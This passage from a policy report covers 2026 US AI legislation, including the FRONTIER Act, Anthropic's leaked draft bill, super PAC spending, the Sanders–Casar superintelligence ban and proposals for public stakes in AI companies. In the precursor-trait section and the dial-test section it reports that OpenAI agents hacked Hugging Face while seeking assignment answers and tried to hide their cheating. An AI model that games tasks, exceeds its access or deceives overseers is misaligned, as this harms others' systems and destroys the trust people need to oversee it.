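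Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the June draft. The new version, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. It would also override fewer state laws than the June draft. These changes won the endorsement of the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the earlier version, according to Capitol Releases. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that he had backed the first draft so that Congress could develop a better one.

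Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it objected to the remaining preemption of state laws and pointed out that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Neither chamber had passed it by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

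### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Safety advocates tended to regard Anthropic as an ally because it had endorsed SB 53 and opposed the 2025 ban on state laws. Some of them had also shown, by supporting the FRONTIER Act, that they would accept preemption on the right terms, and Anthropic was in effect offering them different terms.

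Anthropic's draft bill would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Outside evaluators would check frontier models and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds mirror California's. But California uses them to decide what a company must disclose, while the draft would use them to limit when the government can act.

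Hashim (2026) sets out the main objections to the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Evaluators would need no licence, could certify themselves and could take payment directly from developers. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model might become harder to stop than it is now.

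Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed to the draft's instructions for the judge, which required considering the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available, so the judge could consider it but would not have to. Suppose an order would cost everyone $2 billion, and without it there is a 10 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of doing nothing is $10 billion, but a judge who followed only the written list would count only the $2 billion.

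Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. Hashim describes it as the target of a "capricious executive branch", and an official who could ban models alone could use that power to punish a company. That would explain the need for a judge, but not why the judge's list was one-sided or why evaluators needed no licence.

The trade also had no safeguard against becoming outdated, because Commerce could not raise the standards later and states would have lost the power to do so. States would then depend on Congress to honour the bargain, much as laid-off coal miners depended on their pension fund. Nat Purser, of the auditing organisation AVERI, said that overriding state safety laws required at least a federal system "that can evolve in time". She had praised the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases carries, so she objected to the terms rather than to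 preemption itself.

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Within days, the company's head of federal affairs promised to rewrite the preemption clause. In December, chief executive Dario Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his staff had gone further than intended, and that he had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

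### Liability for harm to children

Every serious federal proposal to override state AI laws, including Trump's, left child-safety laws alone. Parents have sued chatbot makers, including OpenAI and Character.AI, after teenagers who confided in the chatbots killed themselves. A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker can't easily rely on Section 230, which covers what users post. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced a bill to let people sue over harmful AI systems as they would over any other defective product. Most other opponents of preemption don't agree on what new law they want.

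The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group, tested how much such positions matter to voters. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with separate samples for the whole country, Michigan and each of five solidly Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah).

Each person read about one candidate for Congress. A computer chose at random whether the candidate was a Democrat or a Republican, and whether the candidate supported liability for harm to children, limits on state AI laws, or faster permits for power stations that supply data centres. People then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The score was the percentage who said more likely minus the percentage who said less likely, so 45 per cent more likely and 20 per cent less likely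 would give plus 25.

| Candidate supports | Democratic-leaning voters | Republican-leaning voters |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm to children | Strongly favourable | Strongly favourable |
| Limits on state AI laws | Strongly unfavourable | Neutral nationally, unfavourable in red states, favourable to Republicans in blue states |
| Faster power permits | Strongly unfavourable | About neutral, perhaps slightly unfavourable in red states |

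In red states, defined here as the 17 where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost support among voters of both parties. A Republican in a safe seat might ignore the Democrats, but would have to worry about a primary challenger who attacked him for siding with technology companies against his own state. This helps explain why Republican governors and legislators were so prominent in the opposition to preemption.

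Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but people may still mispredict their own votes. Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking these answers "with a grain of salt". Respondents were also thinking about a single issue. When the Democratic pollster David Shor's firm asked voters to rank 39 issues, AI came 29th, according to Rogelberg.

The state results are less certain than the national ones. If the seven samples were equal in size and half the people in each leaned Republican, about 150 Republicans per state would have judged each position. Even a simple percentage would then have a margin of error of about eight points. For example, Michigan Republicans reacted especially badly to preemption, yet Republican candidates faced no penalty across the 17 closely divided states as a group.

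The institute, which had campaigned against preemption before it ran the survey, concluded that no pro-AI position helps a candidate. That overstates its results, because Republicans in blue states preferred Republicans who supported preemption. The institute also didn't ask about a bill like FRONTIER, which would replace state rules with federal ones. Voters who dislike a ban on state rules with no federal replacement might accept such a bill.

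### What the AI committees' money bought

The AI industry was also trying to influence Congress through two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its main donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Each network runs one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts total spending by AI committees at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

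| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| Illinois 2nd, Democratic primary | Over $1 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | About $1 million against Jackson | Jackson lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Graham lost |
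| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The Illinois figures come from Fortune (2026). The South Carolina total includes a separate committee that promotes data centres.

Leading the Future targeted Bores because he had co-written the RAISE Act. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had Michael Bloomberg's financial backing and was already the favourite. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI camps that he would not take direction from them, then promised much the same regulation as Bores had. In an account that Encode published, Bores's supporters say the attacks may even have won him votes. Adam Kovacevich, of the Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks were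 mainly addressing other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's consent will face a well-funded opponent, while Public First wanted to show that they will also have well-funded support.

If so, the threat faded quickly. Leading the Future still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but it avoided most close contests that autumn. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future lost its largest bet on such a race in South Carolina, where the Democrat, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost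 in South Carolina*, also notes that most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost.

Democrats did well generally that year, so those defeats are weak evidence about AI policy. The networks' victories are weaker still, since most came in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading a win rate can be, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

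Smith (2026) points out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, though Trump can still veto what they pass. Democrats don't agree on a bill. According to Winsor (2026) in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, some are working with Republicans on modest rules, while others, including the sponsors of a ban on superintelligence, want far stronger ones. Child-safety groups and unions could now accept a federal law that overrides state AI laws but exempts the ones they care about. AI safety advocates would then have much less help defending SB 53 and the RAISE Act than they had in 2025.

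## The proposed ban on superintelligence

AI safety advocates would be in a stronger position if more of their allies shared their main fear, that people could lose control of advanced AI. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Pro-Human AI Declaration to win support from left and right. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, sums up its principles as protecting human agency, avoiding concentrations of power and holding companies accountable. The declaration also opposes building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. The institute made the same demand in an October 2025 statement that Steve Bannon signed.

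Principles this broad are easy to accept. A union can interpret "human agency" to mean that workers have a say over software at work, and a religious conservative can interpret it to mean that parents control their child's phone.

### Sanders, Bannon and China

On September 15 the institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Bernie Sanders spoke, followed by Bannon. Sanders told AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who want strict rules. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Both wanted people to stay in control of AI and did not trust the companies' owners to ensure it.

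Sanders and Bannon disagree about China. Sanders wants President Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before Congress regulates AI at home.

Both address the problem that a pause in one country gives the other time to catch up. Suppose Chinese companies are eight months behind American ones. If the Americans stop, the Chinese will catch up in eight months, or in sixteen if a chip shortage halves their speed. Bannon's policy could therefore allow more time for a temporary pause, but a permanent ban would outlast any lead.

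A treaty could last longer, but only if each country could check that the other was obeying it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft of such a treaty, includes methods for finding and monitoring existing AI chips. China would have to accept that monitoring, and it might be less willing to do so if the United States was already cutting off its chip supply.

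Trump supports neither man's approach to AI. That September, the week Xi visited Washington, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Which laws could both sides pass?

Bannon has no vote in Congress, so legislation depends on what senators such as Josh Hawley would pass with Democrats. In September 2025, Hawley introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. It has one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under the text on congress.wiki, officials would have to prepare options for managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", which a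 socialist could vote for without much difficulty.

Limits on chip exports are another candidate. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists a bipartisan Senate bill on the subject, which went to the banking committee in April. Sanders's own bill to halt data-centre construction would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect people from AI's dangers. He and Bannon's allies could therefore agree to impose controls now, but they would probably disagree about lifting them. Sanders could agree to lift the controls in exchange for a treaty, while Bannon wants to keep American technology from China even if it signs one.

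### What Sanders and Casar want to ban

Sanders went much further than Hawley on September 23, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. One covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers a system that could work out how to destroy humanity or take power away from it, and then do so. Three weeks earlier, the sponsors had proposed a lower threshold in Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, which included systems that "match"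 people across "a broad range" of domains.

Whether a model meets even the higher bar depends on which tasks officials count. Suppose a model beats people at nine in ten short tasks, such as solving an equation, but only one in ten long projects, such as running a small business. On a list of 70 short tasks and 30 long projects, it beats people at 66 and counts as superintelligent. If the list instead has 30 short tasks and 70 long projects, it beats them at only 34 and doesn't count. Officials would also have to decide whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert.

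The pause would apply to systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded it. European law uses the same threshold to decide which models need extra testing and reporting, but does not stop companies from training them.

According to Stan, the American pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it sooner by approving weak rules. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a federal charter, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies what the sponsors call the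 "corporate death penalty".

### Would the ban cover today's AI?

A ban that took effect only once someone had built superintelligence might come too late, since a system able to overthrow a government could presumably also resist inspectors. The bill therefore also bans systems with "precursor" traits. Governments similarly restrict enriched uranium as well as finished nuclear bombs.

The comparison is less convincing for traits that are also useful. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill defines a precursor as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Five of the six are below, with the evidence that existing AI already has them.

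| Precursor trait | Evidence in existing AI |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI used in research |
| Getting around restrictions to hack computers | OpenAI's agents hacked the website Hugging Face |
| Deceiving people | The same agents tried to hide their cheating |
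| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Researchers have used AI to create new viruses, which is a related skill |
| Changing its own functions | Unclear, because an agent may rewrite the software around a model without changing the model |

The first row relies on an estimate that Reason cites from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Anthropic might argue that doubling the rate of improvement does not "greatly" accelerate research. But Reason notes that the ban also covers automating research, without the qualifier "greatly," and that the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research.

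Sanders and Casar may well want the ban to cover existing systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says companies are already losing control of their models. It also quotes earlier promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt or delay work if their technology outran their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for "medical breakthroughs". The ban would probably not affect a small program that reads X-rays, but it might affect a general model that helps a chemist design drugs, because the same model may be able to hack a computer.

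The bill would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from a model, which might let the company keep the model once it has been changed. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who knew there was a serious chance that a model would develop a banned trait and carried on could therefore face those penalties, even if they hoped to avoid the trait.

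Some people in the industry say a compulsory American pause makes no sense without an international agreement. Casar replied that letting companies set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good case against self-regulation, but it doesn't address China. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American pause would start immediately and a treaty could take years.

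Even some allies think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Earlier that month, he had called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi.

### A divided left

Left-wing critics such as Richard Seymour have a more basic objection. They see fear of superintelligence as "criti-hype", criticism that reinforces the industry's hype, and say it distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The writer who made this case against Sanders in The Nation preferred Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. But the data-centre bill that she and Sanders proposed begins by citing warnings from AI executives and scientists, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence. The two politicians differ more in what they talk about than in the legislation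 they sponsor.

If Seymour is right that superintelligence is a fantasy, a ban on it would stop nothing, while the pause would still restrain companies he distrusts. He could support the bill on those grounds. The drawback for sceptics is that Congress has limited time, and spending months defining superintelligence would leave less of it for deepfakes or the surveillance of workers.

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, expects an "existential catastrophe" if development continues as it is. Their endorsements are hard to dismiss as marketing because they could lose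 their jobs if the bill passes.

The building trades have more to lose from a pause than these critics do. Companies would still need data centres to run existing models, but they would have less reason to build the largest new ones. The alliance at the Assembly offered construction workers nothing in return.

In Britain, a Labour MP has proposed a similar ban with help from the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that a speech for the bill called superintelligence a "rogue power" inside the country's data centres and urged colleagues to "take back control". That was the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union, and it may have been chosen to appeal to conservatives.

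### Which warnings persuade people?

In late July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious used dial tests to compare how liberal and conservative men and women responded to arguments about AI risk. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name who paid for the research, but the firm was clearly looking for ways to build support for safety rules.

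The first script told people to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Like Seymour, conservatives were unmoved by executives' warnings about their own products, but liberals found the script fairly convincing.

For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the Hugging Face attack. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the attack, looking for the answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Most people in the sessions had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" on both groups' willingness to believe in catastrophic risks.

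The research does not isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. A fair test would have assigned people at random to scripts that differed only in that story. Focus groups are also too small to measure national opinion, and Engagious wrote the "techno-optimistic" script that it then found weak.

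The results on policy are still useful to anyone trying to write a law for both sides. Liberals and conservatives supported six measures:

- government testing of AI systems for risks
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

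In the first round, people supported these measures whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. Seymour and Scholz might not need to settle their disagreement before backing the same testing law.

Conservatives accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. Proposing a new cabinet department is therefore a poor way to introduce the subject to conservatives, and it won't automatically reassure liberals either. Some conservative men feared that China would carry on while the United States held back, but most of them supported a binding international agreement, a position closer to Sanders's than to Bannon's.

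### Democrats and the 2028 election

Democratic politicians were more cautious than the focus groups. In August Sanders had called on AI companies to stop building machines that people cannot control. Reporters then asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates whether they agreed. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that none of them embraced the idea. About half, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg, did not reply. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, gave the most direct answer: "A pause is fine — but then what?"

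Under Sanders and Casar's bill, a department would use the time to write rules. But a candidate who endorsed the bill would have to defend the department, the prison sentences and the risk that China would catch up. Saying nothing was also politically risky. The progressive pollster Adam Carlson worried that Vice President JD Vance might become the first major candidate other than Ocasio-Cortez to support a data-centre moratorium, which would make every Democrat who followed look slow.

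Candidates began to act on AI regulation in September, after the Hugging Face incident became widely known. Newsom ordered faster work on a California law that provides for independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan for regulation. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, progressives in Congress wanted presidential candidates to make the ban a priority.

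By October the party was talking about technology far more. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that 21 possible candidates nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X between January 1 and October 15, and nearly tripled them in press releases. Only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases. The research firm Upswing did the count for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants technology regulated and so had an interest in the result.

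The figures are a better guide to what Democrats think voters care about than to Democrats' own views on superintelligence. The press releases mentioned data centres and phone bans in schools most often. A candidate can oppose a local data centre or support a phone ban in schools without taking a position on whether AI might end civilisation.

### A narrower ban

Representative Ro Khanna of California, another possible candidate, had not embraced Sanders's pause in August, but at the end of September he announced a bill that included a temporary ban on "recursive" AI. He said the risk of extinction had to be taken seriously, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI that designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. People who fear superintelligence often expect this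 process to produce it, perhaps too quickly for anyone to intervene.

Casar took up the same idea in November, telling the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Such a bill could leave today's products on sale and create no new department. It would also threaten fewer construction jobs than a general pause, so several of the groups with reason to oppose the September bill would have less reason to oppose this one.

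The companies would have more to fight about, because they already use AI heavily in their research. Congress would also have to decide how much AI help to allow. Suppose a research project takes ten months, five of them spent writing code. If AI writes the code five times as fast, the coding takes one month and the whole project takes six. Research would then be about 1.7 times as fast, which is a large acceleration, but people would still choose the experiments and interpret the results, so AI would not yet be improving itself without them.

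When the podcast's host asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. According to Reason, the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The nearest equivalent in the bill is the first precursor trait, which might already cover the code-writing AI in this example. A workable law would need a clearer limit, such as a ban on letting AI run experiments and train its successor without human approval at each stage. Inspectors would need access to companies' internal records, because a company can use AI to improve AI without releasing anything.

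Even with the new Democratic majorities, Casar will need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

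## Public ownership and other ways to share the gains from AI

In June 2026, three months before he proposed a ban on superintelligence, Bernie Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. The ban would protect people from one danger but wouldn't give them a share of what AI earns. President Trump, Steve Bannon and OpenAI have also suggested public stakes, of very different sizes. A large enough stake might turn people who see AI only as a threat into part-owners who want it to succeed.

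### How a public stake would work

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. Sanders's proposed fund would get its shares through a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that a company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business so that the tax applied only to AI. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the shares' average value on payments to the public and on needs such as housing and health care. The fund could not sell its shares. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares.

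Existing shareholders, including pension funds and employees who own stock, would bear the cost of the tax. Sanders argues that the public already has a claim, because AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Critics reply that the tax would violate property rights and discourage investment. Investors who expect to lose half of a successful company will put less money into the next one, unless they believe the tax will happen only once.

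Bannon, like Sanders, wants the government to take half by force, while Trump and OpenAI have a much smaller, voluntary gift in mind. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports industry estimates of 1 to 5 per cent. In July OpenAI discussed giving 5 per cent of itself, worth about $42.6 billion according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. It hoped its rivals would match the gift, but none had agreed to.

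Trump's officials disagreed about where the shares should go. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts the government is starting for young children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a wealth fund. The talks with OpenAI were still at a very early stage in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Sanders's bill, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January unless it passes first, and its passage is unlikely under Republican control, according to Roll Call.

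### What a stake in Anthropic would pay

Anthropic's market value was about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. A 10 per cent public stake would be worth $175 billion. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of that each year, it would divide $7 billion among 340 million Americans, or a little over $20 each. The table shows what larger stakes would pay.

| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout at 4% | Per person |
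|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of Anthropic | $175 billion | $7 billion | $21 |
| 50% of Anthropic | $875 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 10% of all the companies Sanders would tax | $1.4 trillion | $56 billion | $165 |
| 50% of all those companies | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $824 |

The last two rows use the $7 trillion value that Sanders gives for his fund in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He assumes a 5 per cent payout, which makes the payment just over $1,000.

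Growth would raise the payment slowly. If the stake in Anthropic gained 10 per cent a year after payouts, the $21 would become $53 in ten years, or $127 at 20 per cent a year. For a 10 per cent stake in Anthropic alone to pay everyone $1,000, the company would have to be worth about $85 trillion, nearly three times what the American economy produces in a year.

The companies would also need cash to make these payments. A company has to pay every shareholder the same dividend per share, so Anthropic would have to distribute $70 billion a year for the public to receive its $7 billion. Under Sanders's version, the companies together would have to distribute about $700 billion a year, more than the total of about $630 billion that S&P 500 companies paid in dividends in 2024. Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. His commission could press them to pay dividends anyway,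 but the money would have to come out of spending on research and data centres, on which the hoped-for growth depends.

Even the full $1,000 would do little for someone who lost their job to AI. It would replace 2.5 per cent of a call-centre worker's $40,000 salary, and a neighbour whose job was safe would get the same amount. An equal dividend therefore gives people more reason to support AI the safer their jobs are.

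Anthropic's own proposal (2026) has the same difficulty. It would extend investment accounts to all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in exposed jobs, and put shares in AI companies into them. A deposit of $1,000 that grew by 7 per cent a year would be worth about $2,000 after ten years. The company concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term, and argues that the government should therefore start them early.

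### Alaska's dividend

Advocates of an AI fund often cite Alaska, whose voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income. Governor Jay Hammond, a Republican, wanted every resident to have a personal reason to stop politicians from raiding it. The state paid its first dividend, $1,000 per resident, in 1982. In 1999 it asked voters whether the government could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget after paying dividends, and 83 per cent said no.

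That loyalty did not protect the size of the dividend. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment by half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because legislators have to approve the money each year. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore full dividends, but the legislature refused to pay them. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when prices were less than a third as high. The savings have been better protected because the state constitution forbids the government from spending them.

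Alaskans have defended their dividend for more than forty years, but there is much less evidence that it makes them want more oil production. In 2020, 58 per cent voted against higher taxes on the largest oil fields. The dividend may have had little to do with the result, because the oil companies employ thousands of Alaskans and heavily outspent supporters of the tax increase.

Alaska's fund also invested its oil money around the world, so residents get paid even if no one drills a new well. Sanders's fund would have to keep its AI shares, which would give its owners a more direct interest in AI's success. But a crash in AI stocks would shrink their payments just when people in the industry were losing their jobs.

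### What the companies would gain

OpenAI made its offer while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Tom's Hardware notes that the offer came days after Washington had delayed one of them. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration. It could also make financial sense for OpenAI's shareholders, who would recover the cost of the gift if better relations with Washington raised the company's value by just over 5 per cent.

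OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, offers a broader programme, including higher taxes on capital and a public wealth fund, as a starting point for discussion. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who described the paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism" because such large reforms would not happen without heavy political work. Leicht wanted the industry to spend its lobbying money on them. OpenAI's president was instead helping to fund Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores.

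Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the need for workers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also describes hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic worries, so a company that eased those worries might find it easier to build data centres. But Anthropic's framework would delay new taxes until unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and the company says it is not ready to advocate particular ones. For now, it has promised $200 million for a fund that will study economic policies (Fortune, 2026), an amount equal to about 0.01 per cent of the company's value in November.

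### Taxes on AI and automation

A tax could raise money sooner than a fund, because the government would not have to wait for dividends. Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that governments tax robots the way they tax the workers robots replace. A newer idea is to tax tokens, the fragments of text that companies count to measure how much their models are used. Sanders's Senate staff proposed a "robot tax" in October 2025, and Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants AI companies to pay into a fund for retraining and infrastructure. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

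An invented example shows why governments may need such a tax. A company pays a clerk $60,000, of which the government collects $15,000 in income and payroll taxes. The company replaces her with an AI service that costs $20,000, and its profit rises by $40,000. A 21 per cent corporate tax takes $8,400 of that. The government therefore collects $6,600 less than before, leaving aside any tax the AI company pays. A 33 per cent levy on the AI service would make up the difference.

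The levy would not save the clerk's job, because the service would still cost only $26,600. The levy would have to be 200 per cent to make the service cost as much as employing her, and at that price the company might not buy it, in which case the government would collect nothing. Supporters of "an automation tax" may want it to pay for public services or to protect jobs. The first aim gives the government a reason to want more AI, while the second depends on discouraging its use.

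Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that AI could make the main existing taxes irrelevant one after another. Taxes on wages would bring in less if people earned less, and taxes on consumption could later bring in less too if AI systems used much of what the economy produced. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) treat the timing and size of AI's effects as highly uncertain. A levy on AI use at least adjusts automatically, since it raises little if AI falls short of expectations.

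A cheaper reform would stop the tax code from favouring machines over training. Anthropic has published a proposal by Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who points out that a business can deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but faces many restrictions on deducting the cost of training its staff. She would let businesses deduct the cost of all job-related training immediately too.

### Shorter hours and a say over AI at work

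Workers could also take part of the gain as free time. In March 2024 Sanders introduced a bill to lower the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years, with no loss of pay. The AFL-CIO and the United Auto Workers endorsed it, but the Senate never voted on it. OpenAI's April paper also proposed trials of a 32-hour week (The Next Web, 2026).

AI might raise output enough in an accounts office to pay for a shorter working week. But a care home needs staff on duty at all hours, so it would have to hire about 25 per cent more people to cover the same shifts. The public or the residents' families would probably pay for the extra staff.

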